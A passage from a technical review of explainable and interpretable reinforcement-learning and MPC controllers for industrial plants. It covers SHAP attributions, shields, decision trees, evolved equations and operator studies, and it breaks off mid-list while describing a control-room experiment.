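Gradient analysis and SHAP disagreed in one setup, which had three compressors and a three-step forecast. SHAP ranked the first compressor's level above the next forecast value, while gradient analysis ranked it below. Both can be right, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input and SHAP measures the effect of replacing the input's value. But operators who saw only one ranking on a control-room screen would not know from it that another existed. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that detects faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark. SHAP and a related method, integrated gradients, mostly picked out the same measurements but sometimes differed.

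Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to a policy that had completed only five training iterations. SHAP ranked the first compressor's level as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy has learned sensible control. However, if the policy did respond most to that input, the ranking was correct and gave a useful warning that the policy was not yet sensible. Engineers who dismiss attributions that look physically wrong will therefore miss the policies that most need checking.

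A better check is to intervene. If pressure has the largest share, changing it should alter the action more than changing anything else, and in the direction that the sign indicates. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes such a test on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's ranking of importance agreed only moderately with the measured effects, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two experiments, and its signs did not agree significantly with them. In a plant, an operator relying on a wrong sign would conclude that high pressure had raised the compressor output when it had lowered it.

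A compressor policy is a much smaller problem, and SHAP may do better on it. The test with hand-picked inputs gives some support, since it confirms that the output falls as pressure rises. Engineers could extend it by taking real plant states, changing the inputs that SHAP ranks highest, and comparing the change in output with the shares SHAP assigned.

### When measurements move together

Plant measurements usually change together. Demand five seconds from now is usually close to demand ten seconds from now, and pressure depends on how hard the compressors have been running. If the software draws each background value independently, it may combine no demand in five seconds with full demand in ten. Training may never have included such a state, but the network's arbitrary response to it still goes into the average.

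Correlation also makes it unclear which input should get the credit. Suppose two thermometers on the same tank always give the same reading, and both are now 10 degrees above average. The table shows the SHAP shares for three policies that calculate an action from the two readings, T1 and T2.

| Policy | Shares of T1 and T2, absent value drawn independently | Shares of T1 and T2, absent value matched to the other reading |
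|---|---|---|
| Action = T1 | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Action = (T1 + T2)/2 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Action = 2 × T1 − T2 | 20 and −10 | 5 and 5 |

All three policies behave identically as long as the thermometers agree, but independent replacement gives each policy a different set of shares, which accurately reflects that policy's formula. The −10 in the last row is useful to an engineer because it means the action would rise by 10 if the second thermometer failed and read 10 degrees too low. But an operator could easily take it to mean, wrongly, that a hot tank lowers the action.

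Matched replacement gives the same answer for all three policies, which suits someone who thinks in terms of one tank temperature. But it gives half the credit to a thermometer that the first policy doesn't use. In this example, adding the shares of measurements that belong together avoids both problems, because the tank temperature then gets 10 in every case. Bezold and colleagues group shares similarly in some of their plots.

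### Explaining an MPC controller

Researchers can test these methods on MPC because they can compare an explanation with the optimisation problem that produced the action. In *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024) used a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose reaction gives off heat. The MPC adjusts the coolant temperature to hold the outlet concentration at its setpoint, and it also measures the concentration and temperature of the feed. They recorded the MPC's moves during many disturbances, trained a neural network to imitate them and applied SHAP to that network.

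They then ramped the feed concentration once. Before the ramp, every share was zero because the background data came from normal operation. Afterwards, the feed concentration had a large negative share and the outlet concentration a smaller negative one, while the share of the unchanged feed temperature stayed at zero. Once the reactor had settled, the outlet concentration's share returned to zero, but the feed concentration's share remained nonzero because the coolant had to stay at a new temperature to offset the changed feed.

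A background of normal operation suits operators better than one of random states, because the shares then show what makes the present action differ from the usual one. Pathak and colleagues report that the results match an operator's understanding of the process, but they describe only one disturbance and no test with operators.

SHAP also explained the network imitating the MPC, not the MPC itself. A network can reproduce thousands of ordinary moves and still get the action wrong when a limit starts to bind, which is when operators are most likely to ask questions. In *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024) acknowledge that this approach may lose critical information. They propose applying the explanation method directly to the MPC, first on a stirred-tank reactor and then on the Tennessee Eastman process, but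 their conference abstract gives no results.

At least one industrial optimiser can be explained directly. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) studied an optimiser that recommends settings for a grinding roll from 22 inputs. They differentiated the mathematical conditions that hold at the optimum to get the exact sensitivity of each recommendation to each input. The resulting shares had a correlation above 0.99 with those from KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating SHAP values, and the calculation was more than 40 times faster. This agreement confirms the arithmetic, but not whether SHAP shares are what an operator needs. Domain experts did give feedback on written explanations that a language model produced from the shares.

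Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, argue that attributing a predictive controller's actions to current measurements leaves out the forecasts behind them. In their example, a greenhouse is at 22 °C and its limit is 25 °C. Forecast sunshine would bring it to 28 °C within three steps, so the model predictive controller (MPC) starts cooling now. The current measurements do not include the predicted violation that explains this action.

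Their software gathers evidence from known physical relations, patterns in past data and the optimiser's multipliers. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) also uses these multipliers for large industrial controllers. The software then tests the leading explanation by solving the MPC problem again. If a particular limit caused the action, relaxing that limit should change the action. This directly tests whether the explanation is faithful, but engineers would have to retrain a learned policy to run the same test on it.

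Naagarajan and colleagues scored the explanations by how well they agreed with causes people had identified, with 1 meaning full agreement. In the greenhouse, their method scored 0.478, compared with 0.311 for LIME, another attribution method. On the Tennessee Eastman process, it scored 0.406. Removing any one source of evidence lowered the greenhouse score by 32 to 37 per cent. On Tennessee Eastman, removing one changed the score by less than 4 per cent, and leaving out the patterns in past data raised it slightly, to 0.415. Combining sources of evidence may therefore help much less in a large chemical plant than in a greenhouse. Experts rated the accuracy of the explanations at 3.29 out of 5.

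### Simulating the operator's alternative

A learned policy has no stored plan to inspect, but engineers can run it forward in a model to predict what it would do. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-step method that compares the predicted outcome with the one the user had in mind. Its example is a simulated agent that crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster.

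1. The user names an alternative, such as going right until the agent reaches a wall and then going up.
2. The software adds a bonus to the learned value of those actions: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a), where Q_t is the learned value and Q_I is the bonus. The bonus fades with distance from the present state, so the agent gradually returns to its learned policy.
3. The software runs both policies in the model and translates the results into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster".
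4. The explanation lists the consequences that one policy has and the other does not.

An operator at the ETA Research Factory could use this method to ask why the controller never starts the second heat and power unit. The software would simulate three hours with that unit running, return control to the policy and compare tank temperature, gas use and cost. Because the bonus fades, the comparison would include how the controller recovers from the operator's choice.

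Simulation reproduces the policy's choices faithfully because it runs the policy itself, but its predictions of their consequences are only as accurate as its model of the plant. An explanation based on the ETA simulator could have led operators to expect the cost saving that disappeared on the real plant.

A single simulated future can also leave out rare events. Van der Waa and colleagues generate theirs by taking the most probable next state at every step. If each of 20 steps carries a 5 per cent chance of overheating, this path contains no overheating, yet the chance of at least one such event is 64 per cent. The researchers mention a full set of probabilities as the alternative, and a controller with safety limits would need it.

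They also showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. The participants preferred explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey measured preference rather than understanding. The best move in the grid was also usually obvious, which may have made explanations of one action seem pointless.

### Turning a question into a calculation

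Operators would still have to know which of these methods fits their question. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, give that job to a language model. The user types a question, the model selects a calculation, ordinary software carries it out, and the model describes the result in words. The system handles five types of question:

- which measurements influenced an action, using a version of SHAP;
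- what the controller expects to achieve, using simulated future rewards split by objective and by time;
- what would happen with a different action, such as setting a pump to 2.5 volts for a while;
- what would happen if the controller behaved differently, for instance more conservatively;
- what would happen with a different controller, such as a simple on-off rule.

Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulation of four connected water tanks. A learned policy sets two pumps to hold the levels in the lower tanks at their setpoints. Its reward penalises level errors and, more lightly, abrupt pump changes, so there are no cost limits to explain.

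Kim and colleagues prepared 90 test questions and repeated the test ten times. The language model GPT-4.1 identified the type of question correctly 97.5 per cent of the time when its instructions included examples, and 96.6 per cent without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7 per cent with examples and 85.0 per cent without. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which fit more than one type. These figures measure whether the software chose the right calculation, not whether its answer was true or useful. The researchers judged the answers themselves and do not report involving any plant operators.

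The system is more likely to go wrong when it has to write new code for an alternative controller. Some programs crashed, and others ran but did not follow the request, such as one to run a pump at full power whenever a tank was low. Having one language-model component check the result and another suggest repairs greatly reduced these failures in tests with ten requests.

Fluent wording can hide errors in the calculation. Kim and colleagues note in their supplement that they corrected mistakes in their SHAP code, so one answer differs slightly from the main text, although they say the conclusions stand. The main text and supplement also conflict on another question, in which a user asks why the controller does not do the opposite, to stop one tank's level from first moving the wrong way. According to the main text, the opposite action relieves that problem at once but makes it worse in the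 other tank. According to the sample answer in the supplement, it amplifies the problem and destabilises both levels.

The system's definitions of ordinary words may also differ from an operator's. When asked for "conservative" control, the system smooths the recorded actions. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, a pump voltage that originally jumped from 4 to 8 volts rises to 5.2 and then to about 6.0. The operator may instead want the plant to stay further from its limits, and slower pump changes can bring it closer to them.

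### Explaining a blocked action

Engineers can explain a safety mechanism exactly even when the policy it restricts remains opaque. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for a shield, a type of mask that uses a model with a finite number of states. For each action, the shield calculates the probability of breaking a safety rule later, assuming that the controller takes the safest available actions from then on. It blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows only the least risky one.

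The explanation has three levels. A decision tree first classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or already unsafe. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in that situation. If the user asks about a blocked action, an execution tree lists the most probable ways that action could lead to a violation. In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies this as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and the second shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. The execution tree shows that keeping the same speed would bring the vehicle to position 5, where even braking would not prevent a collision.

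Rieder and colleagues tested the method on an icy grid with holes, on simulated highway driving and on a taxiing aircraft. On the grid, each move had a 5 per cent chance of slipping. In one state the shield blocked a move north because the listed paths into a hole had a total probability of 8 per cent, above the risk threshold of 7.5 per cent. The table compares the size of the shield's lookup table with the number of nodes in the trees for three of the other tests.

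| Task | Lookup table | Single tree for the whole shield | Tree that classifies situations | Tree of allowed actions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The decision trees reproduce the shield without error, but they do not explain the policy network. An operator could learn from them why the controller is not allowed to turn off a boiler, but not why it chose one permitted setting over another. The execution tree also assumes that the safest possible actions follow the blocked one, while the learned policy might do something riskier.

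Applying the method to a plant would require dividing continuous measurements into ranges. Ten measurements with ten ranges each would give 10 billion states, although a shield needs to model only the part of the plant that affects safety. Rieder and colleagues use tree size to measure how easy an explanation is to understand, and leave a user study to future research.

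## Can the controller be built so that people can read it?

An explanation of a neural network may not match what the network does. A controller that is itself a short rule avoids this problem, because people read the same rule that runs the plant. Engineers can search only among readable policies and score each one on how well it controls the plant, or they can train a network and fit a readable copy to its actions. Researchers have tried both routes with recipes, equations, decision trees and program code, almost entirely in simulation. Their controllers handle limits through penalties or weighted rewards, or have no limits, and none was trained under the cost limits of a formal constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

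### Learning the numbers in a recipe

Many batch plants already run on a readable policy called an operation recipe. A recipe divides the batch into phases and each phase into steps, and each step either sets something or waits for a condition. A recipe for filling and emptying a tank might read:

1. Run the feed pump at rate Θ₁.
2. Wait until the level reaches Θ₂.
3. Stop the pump and wait for time Θ₃.
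4. Open the outlet valve to Θ₄ per cent.
5. Wait until the level falls below Θ₅.

Experts usually find the numbers in an operation recipe by trial and error and then leave them fixed. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia keep the experts' steps and use reinforcement learning to choose the numbers.

The test used a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor and a recipe with three phases and 14 parameters. Each phase has its own reactor temperature setpoint and its own two gains for the main temperature loop, which makes nine parameters. The other five are the slopes of two feed ramps, the total mass that ends the first phase, and the feed rate and elapsed time that can end the second.

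A neural network still picks the values. It takes the state of the reactor, the values already chosen and the current step as input, and outputs the next value. Once it has set every value for a phase, the phase runs to its end and the network receives the reward for the whole phase. Before a phase begins, an operator can therefore read its temperature target and the condition that will end it, but not why the network chose those values. The constrained normalizing flows described earlier have the same limitation, because they also contain a network that people can't read.

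Training discourages breaking the limits only through a heavy penalty in the reward, so it does not guarantee that the limits hold. The recipe's structure gives some protection, because engineers can restrict each parameter to a range that experts have certified.

For comparison, Brandner and Lucia trained 288 agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the network sets the feed and two water temperatures directly at every time step. Only 58 of these agents finished all 50 test batches within five hours each, and only two of those broke limits in less than 5 per cent of states. The better of the two broke a limit in 1.54 per cent of states and was slower on average than a fixed recipe. The recipe agents broke no limits in the 50 batches and finished more than an hour faster on average than the fixed recipe. Model predictive control (MPC) with a perfect model of the reactor was faster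 still. The recipe agents' 50 clean batches are encouraging, but a controller that breaks limits in up to about 6 per cent of batches could plausibly produce the same result.

The recipe agent makes 14 decisions per batch, while the direct agent makes about 400, judging by its violation figures, so the direct agent has much more to learn. The best recipe agents improved little after 40,000 training steps, or about 2,900 batches if each step sets one parameter. Brandner and Lucia argue that ordinary reinforcement learning needs far more data. This is plausible given how many direct agents failed, but they plot learning curves only for the recipe agents. No plant could run 2,900 experimental batches, so even the recipe method depends on a good simulator.

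### Evolving an equation

A recipe needs an expert to supply its structure. An older line of industrial research searches for the structure too, and goes back to Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*. Genetic programming improves a population of candidate formulas by selection and recombination:

1. Train a neural network on recorded operating data to predict how the plant responds. This is the world model.
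2. Generate random equations from the plant's variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and "if".
3. Run each equation as a controller in the world model and add up its reward.
4. Keep the better equations, swap parts between them, adjust their constants and add some new random ones.
5. Repeat for 1,000 generations and return the best equation found at each level of complexity.

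The complexity score adds 1 for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for each division, 4 for each hyperbolic tangent and 5 for each "if". Engineers can then decide how much extra complexity a gain in performance is worth.

Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, give an example for a standard test problem in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright:

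action = 6.98θ + 2θ̇ + ρ + 0.94ρ̇

Here θ is the angle of the pole, ρ is the position of the cart, and a dot means the rate of change. A person can check the equation by hand. A pole leaning by 0.1, with everything else at zero, gives an action of about 0.7, and a cart displaced by about 0.7 in the other direction would cancel that action. The equation's average penalty was 2.73, compared with 3.01 for a linear controller from classical control theory and 3.04 for a hand-tuned PID controller.

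They also evolved an equation for a physical cart, using data from a person driving it with a game pad:

action = 25θ_t − θ_{t−9} / (0.65 + θ̇_{t−8}) + ρ_{t−7} + ρ̇_{t−1}

The subscripts count time steps, so θ_{t−9} is the angle nine steps ago. This controller balanced the pole at the first attempt, but anyone reading the equation can see that it divides by zero if the angular velocity eight steps ago was −0.65. Near that value, the action becomes extremely large. An engineer could quickly add a safeguard. A comparable fault in a neural network might stay hidden until a test triggered it.

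A simpler method is to train a network first and then evolve an equation that reproduces its actions. This is ordinary curve fitting and doesn't require simulating every candidate equation. But curve fitting treats all errors of the same size alike, while a controller can tolerate a large error at a quiet moment but not a small one at a critical moment. Hein and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing imitation with direct evolution. On a simple task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, imitation worked almost as well. On the cart and pole, direct evolution was better at almost every level of complexity, and on the Industrial Benchmark, imitation failed completely.

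The Industrial Benchmark simulates the difficulties of a real plant, such as delays, noise and hidden conditions, but does not model any particular plant. The controller adjusts three variables, called velocity, gain and shift, and takes 180 inputs, six measurements from each of 30 time steps. The reward at each step is minus the sum of resource consumption and three times equipment fatigue, so fatigue is penalized at a fixed rate but not kept below a set limit.

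A neural-network policy for this task has a complexity score of 43,617. Equations with a score of 11 or more outperformed it on the benchmark itself, although the network usually did better in the world model. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted the world model, learning to exploit its errors. Separate runs produced similar equations. For example, the formula for shift always combined the setpoint with the value of shift from two to four steps earlier.

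### Decision trees small enough to read

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the tank below 60 °C?", that ends in an action. In a tree of depth 3, an operator answers at most three questions to find the action, and the whole policy has at most eight rules. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 rules. An operator can still trace one decision through it easily, but nobody can keep the whole policy in mind.

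*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) searches for the best decision tree of a fixed depth. It estimates how good each state is under the current tree, finds the tree that chooses the best actions according to those estimates, and repeats. In one example, a tiger chases a randomly moving antelope on a grid. Eight rules cover all 625 states and correspond to recognisable tactics, such as closing the horizontal gap first when the antelope is against the left wall and the tiger is far away.

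Across nine tasks, the normalised return of depth-3 trees varied widely. It was 1.00 on one communication task, 0.84 on the tiger task and almost zero on two others. A good small tree may still exist where the score was low, because the search can miss it. On one task the method scored −0.01 from a random start and 0.64 when it started from a tree found by other software.

Accepting slightly worse performance can allow a much shorter decision tree. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a slippery maze in which the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. A tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. The smaller tree avoids one awkward corner and chooses bad moves inside it, but this has little effect on the average because the robot rarely goes there. Software that copied the best policy could not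 find this tree, because it would also try to reproduce the correct moves in that corner.

The method works by elimination. The software calculates the best policy that any tree in a large set could match. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the software discards the whole set. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether a tree in the set can represent the policy exactly. If none can, the software splits the set and tries again.

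In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) instead record the actions of a trained network, fit a tree with up to 1,024 leaves to them, and then remove branches. After each edit, the software runs the tree again and keeps the edit only if the reward has not fallen too far. This leaves a record of how each simplification affected the reward.

The table gives examples of how much performance smaller trees lose. In the results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, 0 per cent is the value of acting at random and 100 per cent is the best possible value. In those from Ringer and Tokic, 100 per cent is the network's reward.

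| Source | Task | Starting policy | Readable policy | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Network protocol, 1.5 million states | Tree with 236 tests | Tree with 22 tests | 99% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Consensus protocol, 23,000 states | Tree with 841 tests | Tree with 452 tests | 99% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Larger maze | Tree for the best policy | Tree 25 times smaller | 76% |
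| Ringer and Tokic | Swimming robot | Neural network | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves | 100% |
| Ringer and Tokic | Running robot | Neural network | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves | 56% |
| Ringer and Tokic | Walking robot | Neural network | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves | 46% |
| Ringer and Tokic | Lunar lander | Neural network | Tree with 32 leaves | 78% |

The running and walking robots lost about half their reward before any pruning began, and 1,024 leaves is far too many to read. Performance also does not fall steadily as the tree shrinks. During pruning, the lunar lander's tree had an average reward of 138 with 116 leaves, but 206 when later cut to 32 leaves. The standard deviations were 164 and 91, so the average alone is a poor guide to how the controller will do in a bad run.

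### Policies written as code

A program can combine equations with tests and use names that engineers recognise. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, 2024) uses a language model to write short Python programs. A simulator scores each program, and the best ones go into the prompt for the next round. One run generates about 10,000 programs. The method uses the language model only at the design stage, so the finished controller contains no neural network.

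Their main example is a motor that has to swing a pendulum upright and is too weak to lift it directly. With x for the angle from upright and v for the angular velocity, the best program amounts to:

- if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, apply −5x − 0.9v;
- otherwise, push as hard as possible in the direction of motion.

The simulator limits the result to between −1 and 1. The strategy is easy to follow because the motor adds energy with each swing and switches to careful balancing near the top. Bosio and Mueller expect control engineers and operators to read and modify such programs.

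However, people can misread even a program this short. The code reverses the sign of the angle before multiplying it by 5, but Bosio and Mueller give the equivalent formula as 5x − 0.9v, which appears to leave out the reversal. Under their own equation of motion, that formula would push a leaning pendulum further over. Engineers who document a readable controller should therefore test the documentation against the code.

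### What a cost limit changes

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a CMDP limit applies to the cumulative cost of a whole policy. A copy of a network is a different policy with its own cumulative cost, so it may exceed the limit even if the network doesn't. The risk is greatest for a binding constraint, because training has pushed the network's cost up to the limit, leaving no margin for copying errors.

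Suppose a plant may start an engine at most four times a day on average. A network makes 480 decisions a day and averages 3.9 starts. A decision tree agrees with the network on 99.5 per cent of decisions, so it differs on 2.4 a day. If a quarter of these start an engine that the network would have left off, the tree adds 0.6 starts a day and averages 4.5, which is over the limit.

The errors can also compound. An extra start heats the tank, and the tree then has to act at temperatures that the network rarely reached and the tree's training examples hardly cover. Xiong and colleagues point out that, in general, each decision affects which states come later, so a fixed set of recorded examples is not enough to optimise a tree. But an extra start might also make a later one unnecessary. The rate of agreement therefore can't show whether the total cost will rise or fall.

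Engineers have to run the tree in simulation and measure each constrained quantity again. If the number of daily starts has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the days are independent, 90 simulated days give the average to within about 0.3. With a limit of four starts a day, that is enough to detect a violation by a tree averaging 4.5 starts but not by one averaging 4.1. To leave room for copying errors, engineers could train the network with a stricter limit, such as 3.5 starts, and then check the tree against the real one.

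Anyone who prunes the controller would need to repeat the measurement afterwards. Ringer and Tokic remove the least-used branches first, but note that some rarely used branches are crucial to the reward. In a plant, such a branch might cool an overheating tank. The controller could lose that branch and still pass a test based only on average reward, so the test should also cover each cost and include runs that start from unusual conditions.

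*Constraint-Generation Policy Optimization* (CGPO, 2024) searches for the best policy of a compact form. At each stage, it calculates a bound on how much better a policy could be and finds the scenario in which the current policy performs worst. It can also find the worst scenario for a policy produced another way, such as a tree copied from a network. The experiments include stock control and water reservoirs. The method needs a mathematical model of the system, which many plants lack.

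Searching directly for a tree could include the limit from the start. One standard way of solving an MDP uses a variable φ(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. A cost limit then needs only one more linear constraint:

Σ φ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

Here c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and d is the cost limit. OMDT, an older tree-search method, already uses these variables, so it could in principle accept the extra constraint. SPOT is faster largely because it treats the states separately within each round, but a cost limit shared by all states would link them again.

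A tree that assigns one fixed action to each state can also lose reward when the best constrained policy is random. In the earlier example of a machine with eco and boost settings, such a tree would have to choose eco every hour and earn 6 instead of 7. The trees of Andriushchenko and colleagues can choose uniformly at random among the available actions, but that would boost half the time and cause twice the permitted wear. The tree would need a leaf that chooses boost with probability 0.25. Engineers could instead give the tree the time since the last boost as an input, so that it could follow the regular schedule described earlier, but someone would have to know that this is the right information to track.

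Andriushchenko and colleagues also substitute a random action when the tree selects an action that isn't available in the current state. This keeps the trees small because they don't have to record which actions are available. A plant would need a safe default action instead of a random one.

### Simple rules and complex plants

Petrik and Luss argue in *Interpretable Policies for Dynamic Product Recommendations* that in many applications a good interpretable policy may be better than a complex optimal one. The industrial experiments support this where the data or the simulator is imperfect. In the 2020 comparison by Hein and colleagues, a method that planned each action by searching the world model had a penalty of 1.25 in that model but 4.20 on the simulated system itself. The penalty for the evolved equations rose much less, from 1.88 to 2.71. A controller that loses less performance in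 the transfer might have done better at the ETA Research Factory, where the learned policy's savings disappeared on the real plant.

These results depend on which network the readable policy was compared with. In the same comparison, a neural policy trained by another method scored 2.83, only slightly worse than the equations. The recipe agents beat direct agents that had mostly failed to learn the task. A readable form seems to help when it builds in correct knowledge of the process or stops the policy from exploiting errors in the model. With an accurate simulator and plenty of training, a network would probably outperform a readable policy, as it did with the running and walking robots.

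The number of variables is a more basic obstacle. The refinery controller at Burnaby described earlier has 108 variables. A tree of depth 3 contains at most seven tests, so it can use at most seven of those variables. Engineers could write a separate tree or equation for each manipulated variable, as Hein and colleagues did for the three variables of the Industrial Benchmark, but then an operator would have to read several rules together to understand how one valve compensates for another. The paper-machine dryer was hard to understand for this reason, even though it has only two steam pressures.

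A readable rule also does not include the reasons for it. If a decision tree starts an engine whenever the tank falls below 62 °C, an operator can predict the start but can't tell whether the threshold comes from the wear limit, the gas price or the heat demand. Engineers would still need separate estimates of reward and cost to find out.

In large plants, readable rules may therefore work better at the supervisory level, where they have to choose only a few setpoints and conventional loops run below them. The recipes work this way, and Hein and colleagues had the same arrangement in mind for gas and wind turbines, where expert-designed controllers already guarantee safety and stability.

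These experiments all either assume that a form is readable or measure readability by counting operations, tests or leaves. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that leaf counts may not match what people find easy to understand, because a larger tree can be clearer if its tests use familiar quantities. An operator might well prefer 30 tests on tank temperature and heat demand to an equation with four terms, one of which divides an angle from nine steps ago by a speed from eight steps ago.

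## Do explanations help operators?

One small experiment suggests that giving reasons helps people learn to run a plant. It is less clear whether reasons help an operator supervise a controller that is already running, because the larger control-room experiments gave people advice and reasons together. All of these experiments used assistants that recommend actions, based on ordinary Markov decision processes (MDPs) or on probability models combined with reinforcement learning. None used a controller trained under the cost limits of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

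### A training assistant for power-plant operators

In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues describe an assistant that trains operators on a simulated combined-cycle power plant. The trainee has to use the control valves to return the drum, a water tank in the steam generator whose level can become unstable, to a safe state. The software compares the trainee's actions with the correct sequence, which comes from an MDP policy. After a wrong or mistimed action, the assistant gives the correct one and may end the session.

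Each explanation consists of the recommended action, a diagram of the plant with one variable highlighted, and a short text. An expert wrote the first set by hand. In one, the action is to close the feedwater valve, and the highlighted variable is generation, because the plant is producing no electricity.

Ten potential users with different levels of experience tested the expert's explanations. All of them saw the recommended actions and were told of their errors, but only one group saw the explanations. After some training, everyone dealt with similar situations without the assistant. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) measured how many trials each person needed to reach the goal without errors. The group with explanations did significantly better, but neither account gives the size of the difference.

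Because both groups had the same recommendations, the difference between them can be attributed to the reasons. Few later experiments allow that conclusion. But with only ten people, one or two experienced trainees in one group could have produced much of the difference. The experiment also measured what people had learned once the assistant was gone, and judging a controller's actions as they happen is a different skill.

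### Choosing the variable to explain

Writing explanations by hand takes an expert a long time, so Elizalde and colleagues went on to generate them automatically. They noticed that every explanation from the expert was built around one variable, the most important in the situation. To find it, the software varies one variable at a time, keeps the others fixed, and looks at how much the MDP's expected utility V changes:

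relevance of X in state s = max V(s′) − min V(s′)

Here s′ ranges over the states that are identical to s except possibly in X. Suppose the expected utility ranges from 20 to 90 as generation changes, and from 15 to 45 as drum pressure changes. Generation then has a relevance of 70 and pressure has 30, so the software highlights generation. If two variables tie, it picks the one whose other values would more often change the recommended action.

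The software then fills in a template. It takes the action from the policy and looks it up in a database of plant knowledge, along with the variable and the related component. A novice gets general facts about valves as well as facts about the specific valve, and an advanced operator gets a shorter text.

The software chose the same variable as the expert in all ten cases of a first comparison. Elizalde and colleagues report generally strong agreement in a second comparison, with 30 states. The software can therefore imitate an expert's choice of topic. However, the learning experiment used the expert's own explanations, and the automatic ones had yet to be tested in this way.

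The rule can also rank a variable highly because it has a large effect on utility, even if it has no effect on the choice of action. This weakness matters more for supervision than for training. If losing generation lowers utility by 70 whichever valve the operator turns, the rule will still rank generation first, although it is no reason to turn one valve rather than the other. The rule that counts changes in the recommended action is closer to what an operator means by "why", but the software uses it only to break ties.

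The same Mexican research programme produced AsistO, a recommender for operators on shift, which Reyes, Spaan and Sucar describe in *An Intelligent Assistant for Power Plants based on Factored MDPs*. AsistO reads the state of a simulated plant, looks up the best action in an MDP policy and shows it to the operator, who decides whether to carry it out. The first version was rewarded for keeping drum pressure and steam flow in a safe region, and a later one for generating power as long as the drum was safe. An expert operator judged the first policy near-optimal in most states. The module for explaining the recommendations was still in development, and the paper reports no test with users.

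One example shows when an operator would need an explanation. If the electrical load suddenly drops, the water level in the drum rises and the conventional controller closes the feedwater valve, even though the drum needs more feedwater. An assistant that correctly recommended opening the valve would be telling the operator to add water to a drum that looks too full, and without a reason many operators would probably refuse.

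### Justifying an action with as few facts as possible

A single variable may not be enough to justify an action. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) write the value of a policy as a sum of terms. Each term is a reward multiplied by the expected number of times the policy collects it. Their explanation keeps the fewest terms that still prove the action is best, even if every omitted term takes its lowest possible reward.

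For example, suppose the recommended action has a value of 61, with 45 for finishing a batch and 16 for saving energy, and the next best action has a value of 40. If the lowest reward for energy is zero, the batch term alone is enough to justify the recommendation, because 45 is more than 40. The explanation would then be only that this action is likely to lead to a finished batch about 0.9 times, more than any other action would. In a model that prompts people with dementia through handwashing, Khan and colleagues never needed more than 6 of the 19 possible terms to explain the recommended action in any of 382 starting states.

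They tested the explanations on 37 computer science students, using a model that recommends university courses. Each student saw five recommendations, three with explanations from the software and two with explanations from human advisers. For the software's explanations, the students' answers were as follows:

| Answer | Share of 111 responses |
|---|---|
| Understood the explanation without other information | 59% |
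| Believed it was accurate | 76% |
| Said it gave extra information that helped them decide | 71% |
| Wanted information beyond what it contained | 69% |
| Disagreed with the recommendation at first | 23% |

The explanation changed the student's mind in 9 of the 26 cases of disagreement. Most of the others still disagreed because the model omitted something, such as their interests or career plans. Many students also asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, and Khan and colleagues extended the software to make that comparison.

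The students' nine changes of mind show that an explanation can persuade, but not whether the students were right to be persuaded, because nobody measured the quality of their decisions and the software never deliberately gave bad advice. In a plant, an operator who resists an explanation because the model has left something out may prevent an accident.

### Faster responses in a simulated control room

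The most detailed experiments took place on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared 23 people who had only on-screen procedures with 25 who also had an AI suggestion box. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. Each person worked through three faults:

- the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, so the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand;
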